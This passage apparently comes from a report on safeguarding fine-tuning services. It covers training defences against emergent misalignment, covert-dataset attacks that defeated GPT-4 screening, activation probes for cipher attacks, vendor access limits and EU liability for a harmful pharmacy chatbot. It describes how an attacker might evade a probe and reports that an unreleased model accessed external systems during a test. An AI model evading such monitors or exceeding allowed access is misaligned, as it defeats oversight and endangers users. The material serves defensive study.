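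The methods are still worth using because they reduce how often a model misbehaves and sometimes how badly it responds to a trigger. But they make a clean result on standard questions less informative. Kaczér and colleagues asked eight standard questions in three formats, which may not have resembled the legal or medical records closely enough to reveal a trigger. A provider that changes the training run should therefore rely more on test questions built from the customer's file.

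### Restraining the features behind misalignment

Penalising every departure from the original model also penalises harmless changes, so some researchers target only the internal features linked to misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues developed concept ablation, in which researchers identify the directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts. They then remove those directions during training, so the model can't reduce its loss by using them. Preventative steering instead adds the unwanted direction during training, but both methods aim to make learning it no longer useful for reducing the loss.

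Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, leave the features in place and penalise any increase in them. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version trained on bad financial advice and looked for features that could both cause misalignment in the original and suppress it in the tuned version. They kept 20. If $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$, the penalty for a feature that rises with misalignment is

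$$\lambda \max\bigl(0,\; z_k^{\text{tuned}} - z_k^{\text{original}}\bigr)^2,$$

and a mirror-image term covers features that fall. Nothing happens unless training pushes a feature in the bad direction, which leaves the model free to change in other ways.

With no penalty, training on the bad financial advice produced misaligned answers to 40% of general questions. A moderate penalty cut this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence, while a very strong one cut it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the penalty reduced misalignment to about 3% and kept incoherence near its normal level.

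The same 20 features, found using only financial data, also reduced misalignment when the researchers trained models on bad advice in other fields and on vulnerable code. Averaged over six fields, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task dropped by about 4% of its original level. A provider could therefore prepare one set of features for each base model instead of guessing what is wrong with each file. In the researchers' own comparison, this method balanced safety and learning better than inoculation prompting, preventative steering or a general penalty.

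When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even with strong penalties. It disappeared when they replaced the tuned model's activity at the restricted layer with the original model's, which suggests that it had come to depend on other features in that layer or earlier ones. Adding some of these features to the penalty kept misalignment lower. *Safety Anchor* (2026) similarly reports that some defences against openly harmful data fail by the fifth epoch. Providers that let customers choose the number of epochs would need to cap it, or test the defence at the highest number they allow.

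Stopping training early takes less compute and often avoided the misalignment caused by insecure code, but it doesn't work for every file. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from bad medical advice appeared early and couldn't be separated from learning the task. They suggest that a lower learning rate may help in such cases. When the customer's task is to give reckless advice, a provider is unlikely to preserve the task and avoid the harm.

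### Defences that assume openly harmful records

Most research on safer training addresses openly harmful data rather than hidden misalignment. Researchers replace a known share of a harmless dataset with openly harmful requests and compliant answers, then measure whether the tuned model still refuses. *Antibody* and *Surgery* are two recent methods tested this way.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, reduce the influence of suspect records without deleting them. For a prompt $x_i$ with the customer's answer $y_i$, the software compares how likely the model finds that answer with how likely it finds a standard refusal, $y_{\text{ref}}$:

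$$r_i = \log\frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{p(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x_i)}.$$

Each record in a batch then gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose a batch has two records and $\tau = 1$. In one, the customer's answer is four times as likely as a refusal, and in the other it is a quarter as likely. The weights are 94% and 6%, so the second record hardly affects the model.

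The method also changes the safety training that comes before any customer's fine-tuning job. It searches for a flatter starting point, meaning model weights at which small changes would do little to make known harmful answers more likely, and it trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated attack. In the main experiment, the share of harmful answers fell from 23.9% to 13.0% with the flatter starting point alone, to 4.4% with the weighting added, and to 1.2% with all three parts. A provider that adopted only the weighting would probably get less protection.

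Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, use a quirk of attention heads, the parts of a model that control how strongly each word draws on others. Many heads put much of their attention on one word, often the first, whatever it means. The researchers measured this concentration, $a_h$, for each head $h$ on harmful answers and on refusals to the same kinds of request. They found that more heads concentrated harder on the harmful answers as training made a model more harmful. Their penalty discourages this:

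$$\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\bigl(0,\; a_h^{\text{harmful}} - a_h^{\text{refusal}}\bigr).$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads. The provider supplies both sets of examples, so it doesn't have to recognise which of the customer's records are bad.

The table compares each defence with ordinary fine-tuning. The two studies used different models and tests, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

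| Defence and test | Harmful answers, without and with | Task accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody, mathematics, 20% harmful records | 23.9% → 1.2% | 10.9% → 15.1% |
| Antibody, mathematics, no harmful records | 2.1% → 1.0% | 12.2% → 15.8% |
| Antibody, general instructions | 39.5% → 24.2% | 61.4% → 58.1% |
| Surgery, mathematics, 10% harmful records | 27.6% → 8.9% | 64.7% → 68.5% |
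| Surgery, mathematics, no harmful records | 15.1% → 5.5% | 67.2% → 69.4% |
| Surgery, larger Qwen model, 10% harmful records | 27.3% → 11.3% | 90.7% → 89.7% |

Antibody was much less effective on general instructions than on mathematics, perhaps because harmful requests stand out less when the other requests are varied. This is a concern for providers whose customers train general assistants.

The most encouraging result here is that Surgery protected the model's refusals even when the file contained no harmful records to find. The method added only about three minutes to an eleven-minute run. But Liu and colleagues trained all the model's weights, while hosted services commonly train adapters. The method also depends on the learning rate. At ten times the usual rate, harmful answers rose to 23.3% and accuracy fell to 6.2%, so a provider couldn't let customers choose the rate freely.

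A covert dataset breaks the assumption behind these tests. In the insecure-code case, the prompts are ordinary programming requests that a model would not normally refuse, so Antibody's score gives little sign that the records are harmful. Antibody's weights also add up to one in each batch, so if every record is slightly bad in the same way, reducing the weight of some only increases the weight of others. Surgery doesn't have this problem, but its reference examples concern refusals, and a model can become broadly misaligned while still refusing most harmful requests.

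Adding safety data has also failed against a real covert attack. Li and colleagues describe an experiment on GPT-4, run through OpenAI's service, in which records with a hidden meaning defeated four plausible defences: data screening, added safety examples, testing after training and a classifier on the model's answers. Each defence mainly dealt with harm in readable text.

Defences are difficult to compare because papers often test them on different datasets. *SafeTuneBed* reports that over 60% of 24 recent defences had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other paper used. It introduces a toolkit for running defences on the same datasets and measures, and demonstrates it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with seven tasks and with harmful records making up 0%, 5% or 30% of the data.

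Lisa, one of the tested methods, alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples while limiting how far the weights can move. With 30% harmful records mixed into Alpaca, attacks succeeded 18.6% of the time against Lisa and 38.5% against ordinary fine-tuning. With no harmful records, however, Lisa did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some tasks, and attacks succeeded as much as 39% of the time. General knowledge scores barely changed. The measure counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, which probably exaggerates the harm, but it did so for all the methods.

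Liu and colleagues found the opposite for Lisa on a clean mathematics file, where it reduced harmful answers from 15.1% to 11.3%. A provider should therefore test a defence on its own models and on harmless files before making it the default. Most customer files are presumably harmless, so a small loss of safety on those could outweigh a large gain on the few harmful ones.

### Monitoring requests with a probe

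Changing the training doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, so the provider may also need to monitor it in use. A classifier can check the requests and answers, but it fails when their harmful meaning is hidden. The tuned model has to decode that meaning to answer, which leaves traces in its internal activity.

In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues trained a probe to read those traces. It takes the activations $h$ at the last token of a text, in one layer of the model, and turns them into a probability of harm:

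$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The model already computes $h$, so the probe adds almost no computation to a request.

A probe trained on one model might stop working after a customer's fine-tuning changes the activations. Youstra and colleagues therefore fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B on various harmless and harmful datasets and trained a single probe on activations from several of those copies. Training the probe only on plainly worded harmful requests was not enough. Adding one kind of hidden content made it much better, and adding more kinds helped a little more.

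Their benchmark, CIFR, includes seven attacks, all using records with a hidden meaning. The probe was trained on four of them. Of the other three, two were unseen variants of familiar methods and one came from a different family. The table gives the lowest and highest share of harmful requests that each monitor caught.

| Monitor | Four familiar attacks | Three unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 96.8%–99.5% |
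| The tuned model judging its own input | 87.4%–99.9% | 88.5%–99.7% |
| A separate leading model | 45.8%–100% | 80.7%–100% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0%–0.2% |

The probe averages 99.4% across all seven attacks, consistent with the claim of over 99%, although it scored below 99% on one unseen variant. Its advantage over the two language-model monitors on the hardest attacks is impressive because the monitors were told to look for hidden messages and given examples. The probe also doesn't depend on the tuned model's honesty, which a hostile customer could train away.

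The probe's false positive rate is less clear. On harmless fine-tunes, the probe was right in 99.6% to 100% of cases, but those tests included openly harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so this accuracy figure isn't a false positive rate. The researchers describe the rate as "low to moderate". Even a low rate could mean many false alarms a day for a busy customer. Youstra and colleagues suggest using two thresholds, with immediate rejection for scores above the higher one and further review for scores in between.

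The benchmark also can't show whether the probe recognises harm or just hidden content. All the requests used to test the harmful fine-tunes were harmful, so a probe that flagged all encoded text would have scored just as well. The probe did handle protein data correctly, so it wasn't just reacting to text that looked strange. Researchers would need to send harmless encoded requests to the same models to find out.

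Another experiment suggests that one probe may not be enough. The researchers removed the direction the probe used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this hundreds of times. Each of the first 100 directions could still separate harmful from harmless text almost perfectly. A probe measures only one direction, so it could miss harm that appears mainly in others. Running several probes would take little compute, but each would add false alarms.

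Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe on the kind of attack Davies and colleagues developed, in which harmless differences between answers carry the information. They also did not let an attacker adapt to the probe. A customer who knew about it could look for training data that kept harmful requests away from the directions it reads, although this might be hard without access to the weights.

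The probe is also built to recognise harmful requests, so it would offer little protection against an emergently misaligned model that gives a dangerous answer to an innocent question. To catch such answers, a provider would need to monitor the model's internal activity while it writes them. The toxic persona feature found at OpenAI would be a natural candidate to monitor, since it responded to small amounts of bad training data whose effects standard questions did not reveal. A provider would first have to learn how often the feature activates on harmless fiction or a customer's collection of quotations from villains.

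### What OpenAI says about monitoring

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring, but its announcements mainly concern its own models. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, the company introduced continuous monitoring and stricter isolation for its AI research after internal tests suggested that its then-unreleased Astra model might reach its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI is also expanding its token-by-token monitoring of models' written reasoning, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test.

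Neither announcement establishes that customers' fine-tuned models get the same treatment. Monitoring written reasoning would also be of limited use for a model that a customer has trained to answer directly, since there may be no reasoning to read.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out processes for assessing and reducing severe risks from frontier models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It takes this scope from legal definitions in California and the European Union. The scope doesn't by itself settle whether a customer's version of a covered model counts as a separate model, as part of the original or as neither. The request monitoring described earlier for GPT-5 doesn't settle this either.

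## Who may fine-tune which models

A provider can also reject a job before seeing any data, by limiting which customers may fine-tune, which models they may use, and which methods and settings they may choose. These limits differ widely between companies. OpenAI, whose service researchers used for most of the experiments on closed models, is about to stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs altogether.

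### How limits on access work as a safeguard

The loosest condition for fine-tuning access is having a payment method. In August 2024, any developer on a paid usage tier could fine-tune GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT-4o* (2024). That wouldn't deter many hostile customers, since a small harmful job costs almost nothing. With access this open, providers have to rely almost entirely on later checks to stop such jobs.

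An identity check makes other measures harder to evade. Limiting attempts, or reviewing a whole account after one alarm, achieves little if a rejected customer can come back under another name. But the check doesn't reveal what a customer intends, and careless customers and victims of tampering would pass it because they are who they say they are.

Large customers may sign individual contracts. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had acquired. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that OpenAI typically relies on custom contracts to make large partners comply with its terms. OpenAI wasn't confident that SpaceX would comply, because of OpenAI's experience with Elon Musk's other companies. The dispute concerned ordinary use of the models, but a fine-tuning contract would also restrain only customers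 who intend to keep it or expect the provider to notice a breach.

Approving customers one by one is stricter. In 2025, Microsoft made customers register and pass an eligibility review before using GPT-5. Access still required approval when Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 out of preview in May. If the application asks what the model is for, a reviewer can later compare the answer with the customer's training file. For example, lists of numbers would look odd in a file from a customer that had applied to build a legal assistant.

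Good vetting also makes later alarms less reliable. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 jobs were harmful. If vetting turned away 2,000 jobs, including eight of the harmful ones, the auditing agent would catch about one of the remaining two and flag 80 harmless jobs, assuming the same error rates. The provider would release about one harmful model instead of four, but only about one alarm in seventy would be correct, compared with one in nineteen without vetting.

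Restricting fine-tuning to older or smaller models limits what a hostile customer can gain, because removing a model's refusals does not add to its knowledge. In August 2026, the newest models that OpenAI listed for fine-tuning were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from April 2025. This restriction does less to protect the customer's own users, since an older model can also give dangerous medical advice.

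Providers can also restrict the fine-tuning method. Microsoft offers only reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, so customers can't specify the model's answers directly, though a bad grader can still reward bad answers. It is hard to say whether this restriction makes fine-tuning jobs safer, because most of the published evidence on screening concerns supervised fine-tuning.

Training settings matter because some training defences fail at high learning rates or after too many epochs. Microsoft describes two ways to train on its platform. The serverless option includes OpenAI's models but has fewer settings. Managed compute gives customers full control on machines they provide themselves, but doesn't include OpenAI's models. Microsoft presents this as a choice about convenience and cost, but it also limits how much control customers have when training OpenAI's closed models.

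### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI. The company is now closing the service in stages and retiring the underlying models on a separate schedule. The October date below comes from Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026).

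| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned can't start jobs |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't start jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |
| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can't start new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

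A model that a customer trains in the first days of January will therefore run for less than two weeks. OpenAI says developers can in some cases buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but doesn't say whether that option covers fine-tuned models.

Reinforcement fine-tuning has effectively already ended at OpenAI. In August, o4-mini was the only model the company listed for it, and Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that OpenAI won't add models during the wind-down.

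Sawers also quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers need fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention safety. Customers suspected other commercial reasons. One, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, thought OpenAI might be winding down fine-tuning to save money, and another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, blamed a shortage of computing power.

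OpenAI gave three months' notice of the GPT-4.1 shutdown. Its stated minimum for generally available models is six months, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. The short notice could suggest a safety motive, but the evidence is weak, because OpenAI doesn't say that safety or compliance concerns applied to GPT-4.1.

The closure will stop new covert datasets from reaching OpenAI's self-serve platform. It will also retire any undetected misaligned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though these can stay in use until 14 January.

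### What providers still offer in December 2026

Microsoft plans to let customers fine-tune OpenAI's older models for longer than OpenAI will. Its June 2026 schedule lets existing customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027 and run the tuned models until 14 October 2027. New customers lose access to fine-tuning when the base model retires, which for GPT-4.1 was due on 14 October 2026. These dates can change. In February, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) gave March 2027 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-4o, and by June Microsoft had extended this to October 2027.

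Being an existing customer is weak evidence of trustworthiness. The same February post invited newcomers to qualify by starting to fine-tune GPT-4o before the end of March. For deprecated models in general, Microsoft asks only whether the customer's Azure subscription has ever deployed that version of the model. A rule like this suits a company winding down a product, but it is a poor substitute for vetting because it could exclude a careful hospital that applied late and admit a hostile customer that signed up in time.

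Google has been adding models that customers can fine-tune. Earlier in 2026, a customer asked on Google's forum how to replace a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro before its planned shutdown in June, since no Gemini 3 model was open to tuning (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). By mid-June, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as available. The only Pro model it lists is the older 2.5 Pro, so the headline is misleading. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* also uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example.

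Fine-tuning Gemini appears to require little. gemini-ex's third-party *Model Fine-Tuning Guide* lists a Google Cloud project with billing enabled, storage for the data and the right account permissions as requirements. Google may therefore offer the newest closed model with the fewest published entry conditions, though it could vet customers in ways it doesn't describe.

What Amazon allows is less clear. Sawers wrote in May 2026 that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but didn't name a version. Amazon's error message about Anthropic's licence terms is consistent with this, but doesn't show which Claude models customers can still tune. Amazon also lets customers tune its own Nova models.

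Mistral has deprecated its own fine-tuning guide, but Microsoft lists Mistral's small model Ministral-3B among the open-weight models it will fine-tune for customers. Google fine-tunes its own open-weight Gemma 4 models for customers, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

The table combines these offers. Some entries rest on documents from May and June 2026 and may have changed since.

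| Provider | Models | Methods | Main entry condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini; GPT-4o for images | Supervised; preference for GPT-4.1 models | Active existing customer, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Supervised; preference except GPT-4o mini | Existing customer |
| Microsoft | o4-mini | Reinforcement | Existing customer |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Individual approval |
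| Microsoft | Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b | Supervised | Azure subscription |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Supervised; preference at least for 3.5 Flash | Cloud project with billing |
| Google | Gemma 4 | Supervised | Probably the same |
| Amazon | Nova | Supervised | AWS account |
| Amazon | Claude, version unclear | Managed fine-tuning | Enterprise customer; Anthropic's terms |
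| Mistral | Own service deprecated | Supervised | Unclear for new customers |

GPT-5 may not stay on the list for long. OpenAI will shut it down on its own platform on 11 December 2026, and as of June, Microsoft planned to retire it in February 2027.

### Whether restrictions matter when anyone can train an open-weight model

Critics of access limits point out that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. A person who downloads them and trains on private hardware faces no checks. Microsoft's *model monday* describes one such model, Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are almost certainly more capable than GPT-4.1, so a hostile customer has little reason to try to get a covert dataset past OpenAI just to fine-tune a weaker model than it could download.

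Not everyone can fine-tune the largest models. Muse Spark Open takes up about 408 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, the format Microsoft offers, so storing the weights alone would require six chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But a smaller model, such as the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, would fit on one, and companies also rent out the hardware. In November 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) announced a preview of Programmed Training, in which customers write the training procedure and Microsoft runs the chips. A host that lets customers write the procedure has less opportunity to add its own training defences, though it could still test the finished model.

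The supply of open-weight models also looks secure. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and more than 20 other companies signed an open letter supporting them. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* argues that Microsoft's interest is in selling cloud computing. That is a reason to treat the letter as advocacy, but also to expect Microsoft to keep hosting such models.

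Supporters of restrictions reply that the strongest closed models are more capable than anything a person can download. The value of restricting a particular closed model then depends on how far it is ahead of the best open-weight one. GPT-4.1 probably has no lead left, so restricting it does little to stop a determined attacker. Restricting OpenAI's GPT-6 models does more, and none of the providers in the table lists them for fine-tuning. The case for restricting Gemini 3.5 Flash is somewhere in between and would depend on tests of dangerous abilities, not on whether the weights are secret.

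Their other reply is that most customers aren't attackers. A careless company isn't trying to evade safeguards, and it benefits if the provider tells it that its data has made the model unsafe. This is a good argument for screening but a weaker one for turning customers away, because a company that can't fine-tune at OpenAI may train an open-weight model instead, perhaps without any outside check of the result.

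Some companies choose small open-weight models even when closed ones are available. Microsoft gives the example of CoStar, which fine-tuned Ministral-3B for the property search on Homes.com because it cost less and was faster to deploy than a leading model. Microsoft ran the training, so it could have checked the job. A provider that wants to protect careless customers could therefore screen fine-tuning jobs on the open-weight models it hosts as thoroughly as jobs on closed ones.

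### What researchers lose

Much of the public evidence about covert datasets exists because outsiders could upload bad data to OpenAI and question the resulting models. This is how they found that fine-tuning could remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals and cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and that in GPT-4.1 this misalignment could depend on context. Davies and colleagues also tested a real provider's screening with their attacks, which nobody can do with an open-weight model on a private computer.

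OpenAI's cut-offs suit businesses that use a model constantly better than researchers. A group that ran its experiments in April 2026 and then spent two months writing them up would have lost access on 2 July, because it hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A new group that wanted to check the paper's results could not have started a fine-tuning job at OpenAI.

After 14 January, researchers won't be able to query their misaligned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's standard service. Existing Microsoft customers could train replacements, and anyone can study open-weight models, which also let researchers examine activations and weights. But most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested didn't reliably reproduce the emergent misalignment seen in GPT-4o, so research on open models can't establish how susceptible GPT-6 is to it.

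Vetted research access would restore some of what researchers are losing. Companies already restrict some models in this way. Microsoft's June schedule lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a "gated research preview". OpenAI advises users of a retiring cybersecurity model to switch to the most capable one "available to you", which implies that access varies by customer. These arrangements cover using a model, but fine-tuning one would need further rules. A provider could approve a named institution and a research plan, keep the tuned models from the public, delete them after an agreed period, and require researchers to report dangerous findings privately before publishing.

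Researchers would need two kinds of access. To study how bad data changes a model, they would need an exemption from the file check and the release test, since those might block the experiment. They would also need an ordinary account to find out whether the checks work, and staff who handle alarms shouldn't know which jobs are tests. Otherwise a provider could make its checks look better than they are by treating the researchers' jobs with unusual care.

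A vetting scheme also gives the provider a say in who investigates its failures. The provider could reject critics, or grant access only if it gets to approve the results. An outside body, such as a government AI institute, could choose among applicants instead, and the provider could object on stated security grounds. Small teams without a well-known institution behind them would still have a harder time getting access than in 2024, when any developer on a paid tier could start a fine-tuning job.

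## Who is responsible when a fine-tuned model causes harm

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. It buys 20,000 question-and-answer records from a data seller and fine-tunes a hosted model on them. Some of the answers are subtly wrong, but the file contains no violence or hate, so it passes the provider's classifier. The fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests and passes the release test. The pharmacy launches the chatbot in January 2027. A woman asks whether she can take a common painkiller with her blood thinner, the chatbot tells her she can, and she is hospitalized with internal bleeding.

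She could blame the provider, the pharmacy or the data seller. No court in Europe or the United States appears to have decided a case like this, so any answer has to rest on statutes and cases about other products. The pharmacy looks the most exposed to liability, though how much of the cost it could pass on is much less clear.

### When a customer becomes a model's legal provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. These duties include documenting the model and having a copyright policy. For models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, they also include evaluating safety and reporting incidents. A customer that modifies someone else's model can become a provider under the Act.

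The European Commission's guidelines (2025) treat a customer that modifies a model as its legal provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. A customer that can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of a fixed threshold, which is $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and $10^{23}$ for any other.

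Training computation is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training text. The model's size is the same in both runs, so it cancels out:

$$\frac{C_{\text{tuning}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{\text{tokens in tuning}}{\text{tokens in original training}}.$$

If the pharmacy's records average 500 tokens and the job makes three passes through them, it processes 30 million tokens. That is 0.0003% of the training total for an original model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The pharmacy would need more than 100,000 times as much training to reach a third of that total. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission also expects that most fine-tuning will not give customers a provider's duties.

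This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of how much damage a fine-tuning job can do, since ten records can be enough to remove most of a model's refusals. The Commission argues that a very large modification can be expected to change a model significantly, but that doesn't mean a small one can't. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so the pharmacy could reasonably expect the Commission not to act against it.

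A footnote in the guidelines may matter more for hosted services. It leaves open whether the customer or the original provider is the one modifying the model, and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor when fine-tuning happens through an interface. The pharmacy never holds the weights, so if control of them is decisive, the provider has modified its own model and would struggle to treat the result as somebody else's when it assesses risk. The provider could reply that the pharmacy chose everything the model learned during fine-tuning. Either argument could succeed, because the footnote calls for a case-by-case assessment.

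### High-risk systems and changes of purpose

Stricter rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as tools that rank job applicants and some medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the legal provider of such a system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A company also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

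A substantial modification is a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Microsoft, lists fine-tuning on different data as a change that might qualify. It also points out that a general-purpose system has never had a conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for comparison. In June, the Commission was still writing guidelines on these questions.

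For the pharmacy, the chatbot's purpose therefore matters more than the training run. A chatbot that explains the leaflets in medicine boxes may stay outside the high-risk rules. If the pharmacy sold it as a tool for diagnosing patients, it could be a medical device, and the pharmacy could become the legal provider of a high-risk system even if it had not fine-tuned the model.

The original provider would then have to help the pharmacy by supplying documentation, describing known failure modes and giving it technical access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Such a clause in the provider's terms could leave the pharmacy with all the duties and no right to this help.

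Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Act's dates below come from the Commission's FAQ and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products placed on the market from that day |
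| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Customers' tuned versions of GPT-4.1 should still be running on Microsoft's service when the August 2027 deadline for older models arrives.

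### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Fines under the AI Act would not pay the injured woman's costs. Her best way to recover them is probably the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

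The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Product Law Perspective (2026) gives the cut-off as 9 December, the date in the original text, but the EU corrected it in May. A chatbot launched earlier stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it. Retraining it on new data could count as a substantial modification and bring it under the new rules.

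The new EU product liability rules expressly treat software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, but they don't cover pure services. The European Law Institute, a non-profit legal research body, proposes classifying software by who mainly uses it in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). Software that users operate as a tool would be a product, while software that a company uses to deliver something else would be part of a service. The institute thinks a companion chatbot for consumers would clearly be a product, and the pharmacy's chatbot looks similar.

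Even if a court called the chatbot a service, the woman might still have a claim. In an earlier case, *Veedfald*, a hospital made a defective liquid that another hospital run by the same municipality used in treatment. The Court of Justice applied product liability to the liquid although the treatment was a service. The institute suggests the same reasoning could apply to software a company makes for its own service, but the Court of Justice hasn't yet said so.

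The directive also limits claims to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination. If the chatbot had given bad tax advice instead, the user would need a different legal basis for her claim.

The pharmacy sold the chatbot under its own name, which makes it a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. A line telling users to consult a doctor would not make a defective chatbot legally safe. The pharmacy also could not reduce what it owes the person harmed by showing that the data seller was at fault, although a court could reduce the amount if she was at fault herself.

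**The provider** could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. It might argue that the model was safe when it first went on the market and became defective later. That defence fails if the defect comes from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, which includes modifications by others that the manufacturer authorises. A provider that sells fine-tuning and runs the job on its own computers does more than permit the modification. The argument that the provider had control would be much weaker if the pharmacy had downloaded an open-weight model and trained it alone.

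The provider has a better defence in another clause, which exempts a component's manufacturer if the finished product's defect is attributable to instructions from the company that made the product. A training file is arguably a very detailed set of instructions. The woman's lawyers could reply that the provider chose the training method, made the model and decided it was fit to release. The outcome could depend largely on which argument a court accepts, and no court has ruled on the question.

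**The data seller** is harder to hold liable. According to the EU directive's recitals, information is not a product, and a file of questions and answers is information. But the directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product, and the pharmacy could argue that training integrates the data into the model. The recital seems to favour the seller. The woman could still sue the seller for negligence under national law, and the pharmacy could sue for breach of contract.

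A company is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, and all three might hope to rely on this defence. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company itself knew. The defence looks weak here because questions built from the training records and checked by a pharmacist could well have revealed the wrong answers. It would be much stronger for a subliminal trait, like the sycophancy that went undetected in four audits in Madl's experiment.

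A hosting provider may also have to keep up with research. The period for judging what a manufacturer could have known about a defect can include the whole time the product stays within its control, and a hosted model never leaves the provider's computers. If researchers published a good test for subliminal traits in March, a provider still running an affected model in April would find it harder to argue that nobody could have known about the trait.

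The woman doesn't have to explain how the model works. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if they don't. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Screening records therefore become evidence, and a provider that logs only whether a model was deployable, as Microsoft does, has little to show a court about how the model answered medical questions.

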